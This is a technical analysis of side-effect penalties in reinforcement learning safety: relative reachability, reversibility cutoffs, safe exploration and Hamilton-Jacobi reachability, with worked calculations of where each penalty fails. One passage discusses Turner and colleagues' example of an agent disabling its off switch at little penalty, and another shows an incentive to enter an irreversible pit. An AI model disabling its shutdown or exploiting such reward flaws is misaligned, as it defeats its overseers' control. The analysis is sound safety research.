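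## Calculations of when a penalty overlooks a distant irreversible loss

Whether a small weight on a distant state is enough to protect it depends on how much the agent can gain by giving that state up. Relative reachability subtracts its penalty from the task reward, so one can calculate when a permanent loss becomes worth accepting for the agent. The calculations below follow from the definitions in Krakovna and colleagues' paper but do not appear in it. They assume a deterministic environment unless they include a probability.

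A loss can be distant because the lost state is many steps away or because the agent will lose access to it many steps from now. The first kind of distance involves the reachability discount factor, $\gamma_r$, and the second involves the agent's discount factor on rewards, $\gamma$.

### States that are far away

Suppose the agent could have reached a state $y$ from the baseline in $d$ steps, but cannot reach it after its action. The reachability of $y$ falls from $\gamma_r^d$ to 0, so $y$ adds $w_y\gamma_r^d$ to the penalty, where $w_y$ is the weight on $y$ (originally $1/n$ for every state). At $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and $d = 1{,}000$, $\gamma_r^d$ is about 0.00004. Losing the baseline state itself would count about 23,000 times as much.

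### Losses that happen later

For the stepwise inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues simulate a future in which the agent does nothing more. They call this an inaction rollout and give it the value

$$RV_y(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j R(s_j;y),$$

where $s_j$ is the state after $j$ steps of doing nothing from $s$. The penalty compares the rollout value of the current state with that of the baseline. If the two rollouts agree until step $k$, and $y$ is unreachable from then on in only the current one, the difference is

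$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{j=k}^{\infty}\gamma^j\gamma_r^d = \gamma^k\gamma_r^d.$$

A loss that begins 200 steps ahead therefore has a weight of 0.13 at $\gamma = 0.99$, on top of any discount for distance. (Anyone implementing this should use the sum. The recursive formula that Krakovna and colleagues print for the same quantity multiplies later terms by an extra $1-\gamma$ at each step, so it gives a different answer. The matching recursion is $RV_y(s) = (1-\gamma)R(s;y) + \gamma RV_y(s_1)$.)

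Without a rollout, the penalty can miss most of a delayed effect, because the agent could still change course. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that it stays on. Disabling the switch immediately gives an attainable utility of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and waiting one step gives $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, since the agent could still disable it at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference between these, only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

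Their planning agents instead compare attainable utilities after doing nothing until time step 9. This comparison includes effects that have become unavoidable by then, with no discount for the delay, but leaves out those the agent could still prevent at step 9.

With the infinite sum, an early gain can cancel a later loss, because Krakovna and colleagues add up each rollout before they take the truncated difference. Suppose a river is carrying an agent to a bank that is 100 steps from an island. The agent can instead steer into a channel that stays one step from the island for $k$ steps and then ends in a waterfall, after which the agent can't return. The island's reachability stays at 0.366 on the bank. In the channel it is 0.99 for $k$ steps and then 0 forever, which gives a rollout value of $0.99(1-0.99^k)$. If $k$ is 46 or more, this value is higher than 0.366, and the loss of the island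 adds nothing to the penalty.

### When the agent accepts the loss

Computing reachability between all pairs of states is impractical beyond small gridworlds, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states. Suppose there are two, a shop and an archive, each with weight 1/2. The agent stands in a lobby with two one-way exits. It can reach both places after leaving by the right exit but only the shop after leaving by the left, which is worth $G$ more for its task. The archive is $d$ steps from the lobby, and for now we assume that neither exit moves the shop farther away.

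With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent pays for the loss once, when it leaves. One step later the baseline is also outside the left exit, where the archive is already unreachable. The agent accepts the loss if

$$G > \beta w\gamma_r^d, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad d > \frac{\ln(\beta w/G)}{-\ln\gamma_r}.$$

Krakovna and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ up to 300, and in one of their gridworlds each move reduces the reward by 1. With $\beta = 300$, $w = 1/2$, $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and $G = 1$, the agent gives up the archive for a gain equivalent to saving one move if the archive is 499 or more steps away. Multiplying $\beta$ by ten would add only 229 steps to that distance.

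The agent's own discounting plays no part in this inequality if the gain and the charge arrive together. (If the gain comes later, $G$ is its discounted value.) It does matter with the inaction baseline, in which the agent never leaves the lobby and could always still reach the archive. The real agent then pays $\beta w\gamma_r^d$ at every later step, and if the episode never ends the discounted total is

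$$\beta w\gamma_r^d\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{\beta w\gamma_r^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the repeated charges total 100 times the one-time charge, so the agent gives up the archive only if it is at least 957 steps away. In an episode with 20 charges, the factor would be about 18. The same $\beta$ therefore deters much more under the baseline that charges repeatedly than under the one that charges once.

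In their later paper, Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for keeping future tasks possible, which in a deterministic environment creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The agent receives a fraction $1-\gamma$ of this reward at each step and all of it in a terminal state. After discounting, these fractions add up to 1 no matter when the episode ends, so a permanent loss lowers the agent's total reward by as much as a one-time penalty would.

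If the archive becomes unreachable only after $k$ steps, both baselines multiply the penalty by $\gamma^k$. Under the stepwise baseline, this factor comes from the rollout. Under the inaction baseline, it comes from the agent's discounting, because the penalties start $k$ steps later.

Discounting also weakens a one-time penalty if the gain comes first and the penalty $T$ steps later, as when the agent commits itself to a route that ends in an irreversible step. The condition is then $G > \gamma^T\beta w\gamma_r^d$. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim et al., 2021) proves a related result for penalties on entering a known set of failure states. If failure follows within $T_f$ steps of becoming unavoidable, some finite penalty makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever it can. The penalty that the theorem guarantees to be sufficient contains the factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$, which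 at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 7.5 for 200 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

Massiani and colleagues also show that any larger penalty works equally well, but this result doesn't carry over to relative reachability. Their penalty applies only to failures, which a safe controller never causes. Relative reachability also penalizes irreversible changes that the task requires, so an agent with an enormous $\beta$ never breaks the eggs it needs to make an omelette.

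Discounting shrinks distant rewards in the same way as distant penalties. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which discounting causes an agent to fail to reach its goal. They argue for optimizing a true cost, such as time or energy, without an arbitrary discount factor.

A one-time penalty for a delayed effect also gives the agent no reason to undo that effect. When the agent leaves the front door open to go shopping, for example, the rollout penalty applies as it opens the door, and closing the door later does not remove the penalty. *Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter* describes the underlying problem as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding incentives for the agent to offset its own actions.

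### When a permanent loss costs less than a short delay

So far the penalty has been too small to prevent the loss of the archive, but it can also *favour* that loss. Suppose the shop is two steps from the lobby through the left exit, and an agent leaving by the right exit ends up three steps from it. With the stepwise baseline, the right exit incurs a penalty of $w(\gamma_r^2-\gamma_r^3)$ for the delay in reaching the shop, and the left exit incurs $w\gamma_r^d$ for the permanent loss of the archive. With the archive 600 steps away and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, these are $0.0098w$ and $0.0024w$. An agent that has to leave the lobby is penalised four times as much for keeping the archive as for losing it, even if the left exit offers no advantage for the task.

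In general, moving a state from distance $m$ to distance $m+1$ costs $w\gamma_r^m(1-\gamma_r)$. Losing an equally weighted state at distance $d$ costs less than this if

$$d-m > \frac{\ln(1-\gamma_r)}{\ln\gamma_r}.$$

We call the right-hand side the inversion distance. When a state is farther away than this, the penalty for losing it forever is smaller than the penalty for moving the baseline state ($m=0$) one step farther away.

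| $\gamma_r$ | Weight $\gamma_r^d$ of a state lost at 1,000 steps | Inversion distance in steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | $5\times10^{-23}$ | 58 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 458 |
| 0.996 | 0.018 | 1,378 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 6,904 |

The first three discount factors come from experiments. In their later paper, Krakovna and colleagues use 0.95 for agents that approximate reachability with a neural network and 0.99 for agents that compute it exactly. Turner and colleagues use 0.996 for their relative reachability agent.

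Raising $\beta$ can't correct an inversion, because it multiplies the penalties for the shop and the archive by the same number, leaving their ratio unchanged. It makes things worse, since a high enough $\beta$ will make the agent leave by the left exit even if the right exit is better for its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by replacing the fixed penalty weight with one that an algorithm calibrates online, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This weight also multiplies both penalties equally, so it can't correct an inversion either.

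The penalty in *Learning to Undo* (2025) has a simpler form, $\lambda(1-\Phi(s,a))$, where $\Phi$ estimates how reversible the action is. The penalty applies once per action, so, ignoring effects on later rewards, the agent accepts a fully irreversible action if the gain exceeds $\lambda$. The penalty does not shrink when the lost states are more distant, but it has the same weakness as the unreachability measure because it does not grow with the number of lost states.

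### Why a distant state is never the only loss

These calculations apply most directly to a small set of representative states. In the full sum over all states, an agent cannot lose a distant state alone. If it could still get back to the baseline, it could go on from there to $y$, so the loss of $y$ implies the loss of the baseline state. The same argument applies to every state on a shortest path from the baseline to $y$. All $d+1$ of them are now unreachable, and with equal weights they add at least

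$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\gamma_r+\dots+\gamma_r^d\right) = \frac{1-\gamma_r^{d+1}}{n(1-\gamma_r)}$$

to the penalty. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$ this is close to $100/n$ for a long path. Nearly all of it comes from the near end: however long the path is, the states on it beyond the inversion distance together count no more than about as much as the baseline state alone.

So the full penalty is positive for every irreversible action. The amount added by losing distant states off the path depends on how many there are at each distance. A million such states 300 steps away add about $49{,}000/n$, far more than the path itself adds, but a million 1,500 steps away add less than $0.3/n$.

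This matters if the task requires an irreversible action and the agent has to choose which one. Suppose each exit of the lobby leads into its own 1,500-step corridor, and the right-hand corridor then opens onto a million further states. Whichever exit the agent takes, it loses access to the lobby and the other corridor, which gives a penalty of about $100/n$. Taking the left exit also cuts off the million states, but this adds less than $0.3/n$, so the two penalties are almost equal.

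If a designer uses only representative states, even the guaranteed part of the penalty can disappear, because those states may not include the baseline or the states along the route. Krakovna and colleagues estimate their future-task reward from a random sample of ten goal states, which in a large environment would usually include neither.

### What undiscounted reachability repairs

With $\gamma_r = 1$ in a deterministic environment, every reachability value is 0 or 1. The truncated difference for a state is then 1 if the agent could reach it from the baseline but no longer can, and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the penalty, before any rollout, is

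$$d_{RR}(c;b) = \frac{\text{number of states reachable from } b \text{ but not from } c}{n},$$

exactly the share of states that the agent has lost, at any distance. It is 0 if and only if the agent can get back to the baseline. In the lobby, losing the archive now costs $\beta/2$ whether it is five steps away or five million. The delay in reaching the shop costs nothing, so the inversion disappears as well.

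The cancellation on the river also disappears, because undiscounted reachability cannot rise during an inaction rollout in a deterministic environment. If an agent can reach a state after waiting, it can reach it now by waiting first. The island's reachability is 1 from the bank and 1 from the channel until the waterfall, and the penalty for losing it is $\gamma^k$.

The factor $\gamma^k$ remains because the rollout uses $\gamma$, not $\gamma_r$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss that begins 200 steps ahead counts for only 13% of its full value, even though the distance to a state no longer affects its reachability. A designer could give the rollout its own discount factor and move that towards 1 too, so that the penalty would depend only on how the two futures end. But then an agent could break a vase today with almost no penalty if the vase would have broken by itself after 10,000 steps, since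 it ends up broken in both futures. Some discounting is needed for the penalty to count the 10,000 steps when the vase would have been intact.

### What undiscounted reachability leaves unsolved

Each state still has a weight of only $1/n$. With $\beta = 300$ in an environment of 10,000 states, the penalty for losing $m$ states is $0.03m$, so the agent will give up as many as 33 of them for a gain of 1. Enlarging the environment reduces the penalty for a loss only if it lowers the share of states lost. If the designer adds a lamp that the agent can switch on and off from anywhere, every state splits into two, and the share stays the same. But if the 33 states are rooms in a building that the agent can't re-enter, and the designer adds 10,000 street locations that the agent can reach whether or not it loses the rooms, the penalty for losing the rooms halves.

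A more surprising dilution occurs with many similar objects. In a room with $v$ vases that the agent can break but not repair, there are $2^v$ combinations of intact and broken vases. Breaking the first vase rules out half of them, breaking the second rules out another quarter, and breaking the $j$th adds only $2^{-j}$ to the penalty before scaling by $\beta$. The total penalty grows with each broken vase, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but by ever smaller amounts. With $\beta = 300$ and the stepwise baseline, an agent in a room with eight broken vases will break a ninth for a gain of 1, because the penalty is $300/512$, or about 0.59.

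Undiscounted reachability also ignores how long a reversal takes. If the agent moves a tool to a place where retrieving it would take a million steps, the penalty is 0 because the change is reversible. Discounted reachability would treat the tool's old position as practically lost, which is the better result for a person who needs the tool this week.

The same problem arises when transitions are random and the agent can keep trying. Suppose a door always opens at the first push, and the agent damages the lock so that each push works with a probability of one in a million. An agent that keeps pushing will eventually get through with probability 1, so $R_1$ is 1 before and after the damage, and the penalty is 0. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the reachability of the room behind the door falls from 0.99 to about 0.0001, so the penalty is almost as large as for a permanent loss. The room is still eventually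 reachable after the damage, but that probably isn't the property the designer wanted to preserve.

Neither version accounts for what the agent would have to give up to reach a state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that reaching a state just one step away can still incur a large negative reward, and they suggest adding a term to account for this.

### Weights as a partial remedy

People value some states much more than others, so Krakovna and colleagues propose giving each state its own weight $w_s$, which the agent could learn from human feedback. In their later paper, they make the same suggestion for the probabilities of future tasks, which they each set to $1/n$ in their experiments.

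With undiscounted reachability, weights can prevent the dilution. In the room with $v$ vases, each of the $v$ states with exactly one vase intact can have weight $1/v$, and every other state weight zero. As long as vase $j$ is unbroken, the agent can break the others to reach the state in which only vase $j$ is intact. Each vase it breaks therefore adds exactly $1/v$ to the penalty, regardless of the order.

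Weights work less well as a correction for distance. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the archive would need a weight about 23,000 times larger to count as much from 1,000 steps away as it would have counted with its original weight at distance 0. But the stepwise baseline moves with the agent. Once the agent is only 100 steps from the archive, the same weight makes the charge for losing it about 8,500 times larger than intended, and the agent may refuse to do anything that puts the archive at risk. Fixed weights cannot correct a discount that depends on where the agent is. (A cutoff, which the next section covers, deals with distance differently.)

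Weights also don't change the factor $\gamma^k$ for late losses or make $R_1$ sensitive to delays and retries. Setting them requires someone to know which states matter. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that would work without a list of everything the agent should leave alone, and the weights for the vases amount to such a list.

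## Thresholds that turn a reachability value into a yes-or-no answer

Thresholded reachability counts every state whose value exceeds the cutoff $\theta$ as 1 and every other state as 0, so a distant state above the cutoff counts as much as a nearby one. How well this approximates eventual reachability depends on the value of $\theta$ and on whether the cutoff applies to $R_\gamma$ or $R_1$.

### In a deterministic environment, a cutoff is a deadline

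If the shortest path to a state takes $d$ steps, then $R_\gamma = \gamma^d$, which is positive whenever a path exists. A cutoff at zero therefore recovers eventual reachability exactly, for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The resulting penalty is the same as the undiscounted one, so it does not depend on how long a reversal takes. A program could find the reachable states without computing $R_\gamma$, by following transitions outward from the current state.

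With a positive cutoff, a state passes if $\gamma^d > \theta$, which is the same as

$$d < \frac{\ln\theta}{\ln\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cutoff of $\theta = 0.5$ is a deadline of 68 steps, and a cutoff of $\theta = 0.01$ is a deadline of 458 steps. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a cutoff of $\theta = 0.5$ allows 692 steps. The strictness of the test therefore depends on both $\theta$ and $\gamma$, and a designer who wants a deadline of $D$ steps has to set $\theta$ just below $\gamma^D$.

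With such a cutoff, relative reachability becomes the share of all states that the agent could have reached in time from the baseline but can no longer reach in time. The lobby example from the previous section has $\beta = 300$ and two representative states of weight 1/2 each. With a cutoff of 0.01, the penalty for losing the archive is 150 if the archive is at most 458 steps away and 0 if it is farther. A short delay in reaching the shop now adds no penalty. Without the cutoff, that delay could be penalized more than the permanent loss of a state beyond the inversion distance.

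The deadline also makes the penalty change abruptly with distance. Suppose the archive is 458 steps away and the agent takes one step in the wrong direction. The archive is now 459 steps away, and the agent receives the same penalty as if it had burned the archive down. If the archive was already 459 steps away, the agent receives no penalty for burning it down.

### How small the cutoff has to be

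A designer can avoid classifying distant reachable states as unreachable by choosing a cutoff whose implied deadline is longer than any shortest path in the environment. In a deterministic environment with 1,000 states, no shortest path takes more than 999 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 999 steps from the target has a value of $0.99^{999}$, or about 0.00004. Any positive cutoff below this value separates the reachable states from the unreachable ones, provided that the values are exact.

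Estimated values need a margin on both sides of the cutoff, so the best cutoff is halfway, at about 0.00002, and the estimates must be off by less than that. With a cutoff at exactly zero, any positive error makes an unreachable state count as reachable. Whether this happens depends on the starting estimates. If a program starts its estimates at 0 (and at 1 for the target) and applies the recursive equation round by round, unreachable states stay at exactly 0, and a state $d$ steps away becomes positive in round $d$. If it starts all estimates at 1, a dead end still has a value of $\gamma^k$ after $k$ rounds, which never reaches 0.

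A higher discount factor makes the two groups easier to tell apart. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the farthest of 1,000 states has a reachability of at least 0.368, so a cutoff of 0.184 tolerates errors of nearly that size. Against this, the equation has to be solved more precisely when $\gamma$ is closer to 1, because a solution that satisfies it to within $\eta$ may be off by $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. Putting the two effects together, with $n$ states the program can afford an $\eta$ of up to

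$$\tfrac12\,\gamma^{\,n-1}(1-\gamma),$$

which is largest at $\gamma = (n-1)/n$. For 1,000 states that is 0.999, where the tolerance is more than 800 times what it is at 0.99. (An agent that learns from samples faces further requirements.)

### Chance and delay in the same number

When transitions are random, a cutoff at zero counts a state as reachable if there is any chance of reaching it, however small. If an agent breaks a vase and has one attempt at gluing it, with a one-in-a-billion chance of a perfect repair, the intact vase still counts as reachable. If every action has a tiny chance of moving the agent to any state, every state always counts as reachable, and the penalty is 0 whatever the agent does.

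A positive cutoff on $R_\gamma$ rules out such remote chances, but it mixes probability with delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cutoff of 0.008 would accept a 1% chance of arriving at the next step, which scores 0.0099, and reject certain arrival after 500 steps, which scores 0.0066. More generally, if the agent arrives with probability $q$ after exactly $d$ steps and otherwise never arrives, the state passes if $q\gamma^d > \theta$, so the deadline gets shorter as the chance gets smaller:

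| Chance of ever arriving | Latest arrival that passes $\theta = 0.5$ | Latest arrival that passes $\theta = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68 steps | 458 steps |
| 0.75 | 40 steps | 429 steps |
| 0.5 | never passes | 389 steps |
| 0.1 | never passes | 229 steps |
| 0.01 | never passes | never passes |

A "yes" guarantees a chance above $\theta$ of eventually arriving, because $R_\gamma$ never exceeds $R_1$. With a cutoff of $\theta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it also guarantees at least a 49% chance of arriving by step 458, because later arrivals score less than 0.01 each. A "no" could mean that arrival is unlikely, slow or impossible.

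A cutoff on $R_1$ depends only on the probability of ever reaching the target. In *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020) study whether the highest such probability exceeds a given threshold in models with continuous states and actions. They note that discounted properties are effectively finite-horizon for approximation. At $\gamma = 0.99$, for instance, ignoring everything after 917 steps changes $R_\gamma$ by less than 0.0001. No comparable guarantee holds for $R_1$, and the threshold problem is undecidable in their general setting.

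Under suitable assumptions, Grover and colleagues can compute lower bounds that converge to $R_1$. If $R_1$ exceeds the threshold, these bounds will eventually confirm it, but they can never confirm that $R_1$ doesn't exceed the threshold. Confirming that also takes upper bounds, which need stronger assumptions, and even both sets of bounds would never settle the case where $R_1$ equals the threshold.

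Finite environments are easier, but even there, according to Grover and colleagues, the most widely used verification programs could until fairly recently return arbitrarily wrong reachability probabilities. The example of 20 heads in a row shows how this can happen. Suppose a program computes $R_1$ by updating its estimates from 0, and stops once no estimate changes by more than one in a million in a round. It stops after 20 rounds and gives the target a probability of about 0.000001. The true value is 1, so almost any cutoff gives the wrong answer.

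Like $R_1$ itself, a cutoff on $R_1$ ignores how long it takes to reach the target. The lock that opens on one push in a million has $R_1 = 1$, so it passes every cutoff below 1.

### Cutting off values and ignoring small differences

A designer could keep the reachability values and ignore small *changes* in them, instead of cutting off each value. The two methods behave very differently when a loss happens gradually.

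Suppose an agent on an island burns planks from the only bridge to the mainland. Each burned plank lowers the probability that the bridge will hold when the agent crosses back by 0.01, and if the bridge collapses, there is no other way to the mainland. After $k$ planks, the mainland's $R_1$ is $1-0.01k$. With a cutoff of 0.5 on the value, the agent incurs no penalty for the first 49 planks, the full penalty for the 50th, and none for the other 50. This is crude, but the agent can't destroy the bridge without incurring the penalty.

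Now suppose a difference of 0.02 or less carries no penalty. The stepwise inaction baseline compares burning one more plank with not burning it, and the difference is always 0.01, so the agent can burn all 100 planks without penalty. With the starting state as the baseline, the differences accumulate, and the penalty starts at the third plank.

The same thing happens with distance. At $\gamma = 0.99$, ignoring differences of up to 0.01 removes the penalty for every one-step delay, which is attractive because those delays caused the inversion. But suppose the agent starts in the lobby, which is a representative state, and walks 459 steps down a corridor that contains none. Each step lowers the lobby's reachability by 0.01 or less, so it isn't penalized. The agent then locks a door behind it for good, and the lobby's reachability falls from 0.0099 to 0. That drop is also less than 0.01, so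 the agent receives no penalty for permanently losing access to the lobby.

A cutoff on the value prevents this because the charges add up. Let $I_t$ be 1 if the state passes the cutoff after step $t$ and 0 otherwise. If nothing changes except through the agent's actions, the stepwise baseline at each step is simply the previous state, and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(I_{t-1}-I_t,\,0)\;\ge\; I_0-I_T.$$

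A state that meets the threshold at the beginning but not at the end therefore adds at least one full penalty, however small the steps are. Without the threshold, the penalties for the individual steps still add up to at least the penalty for the overall difference. This no longer holds if each step's difference counts only when it reaches a minimum size.

### Refusing actions when return is unlikely

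Work on safe exploration uses cutoffs as constraints, usually on the agent's chance of getting back to where it started. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a policy $\delta$-safe if an agent recalled at a random time can get home with probability at least $\delta$. The recall comes with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, where $\gamma$ is their discount factor. The way home is not discounted, so the cutoff applies to an undiscounted probability. They mention that their method also supports a stricter version, in which the agent must get home within a set number of steps with probability $\delta$. This sets the deadline and the probability separately, which a cutoff on $R_\gamma$ can't do.

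The constraint applies to whole policies because, as Moldovan and Abbeel show by counterexample, one cannot always sort individual states or actions into safe and unsafe. For example, an action might strand the agent permanently one time in ten. A rule that forbids only actions with a chance of return below 0.8 would always allow this action, yet an agent that took it ten times would have only a 35% chance of still being able to return. A cutoff of 0.95 on single actions would forbid taking it even once. Requiring the whole policy to have at least a 0.8 chance of return would allow the agent to take the action twice, for an overall chance of 0.81, but not three times, assuming the agent is recalled only after taking these actions.

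In another of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, an agent considers two possible environments equally likely. The home state is reachable with certainty in both, but by different routes, so no single return policy is sure to work. They therefore require one return policy that succeeds with probability $\delta$ averaged over the agent's beliefs. Checking whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, and they enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute.

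They tested this on a simulated Mars rover that could drive down steep slopes but not back up, and measured how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its terrain map in 15,000 steps. Without a safety constraint, the reduction was only 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. With the cutoff on return, $\delta$, set to 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70, the reduction was 7,680, 12,660 and 35,975. A cutoff of 1 made safe exploration impossible. In this terrain, a moderate cutoff therefore helped the mapping itself, which went badly at both extremes.

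*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) applies the cutoff to single actions. Its agent learns one policy for the task and another for resetting the environment. Before each task action, the agent checks the reset policy's value for that action and switches to the reset policy if the value is below a cutoff $Q_{\min}$. In a small gridworld, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of resets that needed outside help by 78%, without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. The agent kept several estimates of the reset value. When it switched to the reset policy because their average or minimum was too low, it failed to solve the gridworld at large $Q_{\min}$.

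Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the reset value as the probability of a successful reset when success gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. With discounting, the value also depends on how long the reset takes. In their simulated robot tasks, the reset reward was between 0 and 1 at each step and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so values ranged from 0 to 100. The default cutoff was 10. If the reward were 0 before a reset and 1 at every step after it, the reset would have to happen within 229 steps to meet this cutoff.

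The actual rewards were graded, however, for example by the distance between a puck and its starting position, which weakens the link between reset value and reachability. An agent stuck forever in a place where the reward is 0.2 per step has a reset value of 20. This is twice the cutoff, so it passes, although Eysenbach and colleagues count a reset as successful only where the reward exceeds 0.7. It would fail a cutoff of 80, which they also tried on the puck task. That cutoff led to 33% fewer outside resets than their lower settings, with nearly the same task reward.

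*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested the Leave no Trace method and several others on simulated tasks with an irreversible region of adjustable size. Agents became permanently trapped more often as the region grew, and nearly always did at the largest setting of a navigation task. They were never permanently trapped in a matched task with the same geometry but an escapable trap. Because these agents have to learn their reset values while already at risk, the result is better evidence about the learned estimates than about how a cutoff on exact values would perform.

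For each recorded transition, the benchmark stores whether the agent can still return and, separately, the minimum number of steps this takes. $R_\gamma$ combines the two into one value. The yes-or-no label records whether a search in the simulator found a route back. An incomplete search would therefore make too many states look irreversible, although Shaik and Venkataraman describe the labels as a lower bound on irreversibility.

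### Multiplying the task reward by a return value

The sketch by Skalse and Abate for keeping the start state reachable uses a soft cutoff. The agent receives

$$R(s,a,s')\cdot\tanh\left(V^*(s')\right),$$

where $R$ is the ordinary task reward and $V^*(s')$ is the value of returning from $s'$, with a reward of 1 for every entry into the start state. The function tanh is 0 at 0, rises to 0.5 at about 0.55 and to 0.995 at 3, and approaches 1.

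One reason to prefer a smooth function to a hard cutoff is that the agent has to estimate $V^*$ while it learns the task. Skalse and Abate require the combined reward to be continuous in these values, so that it converges to the correct reward as the estimates converge. With a hard cutoff, the reward for a state whose true value lies exactly at the cutoff could keep switching on and off however accurate the estimates became.

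But $V^*$ is not $R_\gamma$, because it pays for every visit. If the agent needs $d$ steps to get back and can then re-enter the start state every $c$ steps,

$$V^* = \gamma^{d-1}(1+\gamma^c+\gamma^{2c}+\dots) = \frac{\gamma^{d-1}}{1-\gamma^c}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $100\,\gamma^{d-1}$ if standing still counts as entering again, about $50\,\gamma^{d-1}$ if the agent has to step out and back in, and $\gamma^{d-1}$ if it can enter only once. The multiplier stays above one half if returning takes at most 518, 450 or 60 steps, respectively. So the effective deadline depends on what the agent could do after it returned, which is irrelevant to whether it can return.

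Repeated visits also lower the effective cutoff on probability. Suppose the agent has a 3% chance of getting back at the next step, after which it can stay, and is otherwise stuck forever. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $V^*$ is 3 and the agent keeps 99.5% of its reward. The reward multiplier drops to one half only when the chance of return is about 0.55%, or about 0.0055% at $\gamma = 0.9999$. Skalse and Abate recommend a discount factor very close to 1, which relaxes the deadline but also pushes the required probability towards zero.

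The construction fails when task rewards are negative. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal, 20 moves away, gives 10. Walking to the goal then gives a total of −10, ignoring the discount on task reward. If the agent instead jumps into a pit from which it can never return, the multiplier sets every later reward to 0. Jumping in therefore gives a higher total, and an agent trained on this reward would learn to do it.

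Adding a constant to the task reward so that it is never negative fixes this in tasks that never end. The constant, which someone has to choose, then determines how much an agent loses by giving up its ability to return, much as $\beta$ does for a penalty. It also gives an agent that has finished its task and expects no further reward a reason to stay able to return, because the multiplier would otherwise have nothing left to reduce. In tasks that can end, though, the constant rewards the agent for taking longer.

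### Values whose sign marks a set

Control engineers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis to find the states from which a vehicle can reach a target or avoid a collision. They give each state a score $l$ that is negative inside the target and positive outside it, such as the signed distance to the target's edge, capped at some maximum $L$. The value of a state is the lowest score that the agent can reach at any time, and it is negative exactly when the agent can reach the target. The cutoff is again zero, but it is now in the middle of the range. The value is clearly negative if the agent can get well inside the target and clearly positive if it can't get near it, so small errors matter only in borderline cases.

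Like the equation for $R_1$, the undiscounted update for this value has many solutions, including every constant below $-L$. To avoid this defect, Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, look for a discounted version. They reject the obvious candidate, which multiplies the score at time $t$ by $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the discount rate, and takes the lowest result. It shrinks later positive scores, which makes them more likely to determine the minimum, whereas discounting should make them less likely to.

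For a single agent that tries to reach the target, however, the sign of the rejected version is correct at every discount rate. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so the lowest discounted score is negative if and only if the agent can get inside the target at some time. The version does lose the margin, because if the agent never arrives, its positive scores and their minimum shrink towards 0. The value for a distant reachable target is therefore only just below the value of 0 for an unreachable one, which is the same situation as with a zero cutoff on $R_\gamma$.

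Akametalu and colleagues instead subtract $L$ from the score before discounting, so that it is never positive, and add $L$ back at the end. If the agent reaches a point with score $-m$ after time $t$, the result is

$$L-(L+m)e^{-\lambda t},$$

which is zero or less only if $t \le \ln(1+m/L)/\lambda$. The sign now contains a deadline. Since $m$ is at most $L$, the deadline is at most $\ln 2/\lambda$, or 68 steps at a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the same as for a cutoff of 0.5 on $R_\gamma$. If the agent can get only a tenth as deep into the target, it is 9 steps.

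Akametalu and colleagues state that no single level of this value marks the reachable set. Every state with a value at or below zero belongs to the set, but a cutoff of zero misses other reachable states. To be sure of including them all, one has to raise the cutoff to $L(1-e^{-\lambda\bar\tau})$, where $\bar\tau$ is an upper limit on the time the agent needs to reach its lowest score. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and a limit of 458 steps, this cutoff is $0.99L$, which includes practically every state. The sets given by both cutoffs become exact as $\lambda$ approaches 0, if the time limit stays fixed.

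Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, study how to reach a target without first entering a failure region. They discount by assuming that the episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and if it does, the current state's score is used as the outcome. They prove that every state with a value of zero or less belongs to the true set, meaning the states from which the target can be reached without failing first. They also prove that raising $\gamma$ never removes any of the states with a value of zero or less, and that under mild conditions these states approach the true set as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

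At a fixed $\gamma$, the deadline also depends on the relative size of the scores inside and outside the target. Suppose there are no obstacles, the score is $a$ everywhere outside the target and $-m$ inside it, and the agent is $d$ steps away. The value is then $a-(a+m)\gamma^d$, which is negative only if $\gamma^d > a/(a+m)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the deadline is again 68 steps if $a = m$, but it is 9 steps if $a = 10m$ and 238 if $a = m/10$. Without discounting, any score with the right signs marks the same set. A designer who uses discounting can easily choose the ratio $a/m$ without realizing that it sets a deadline.

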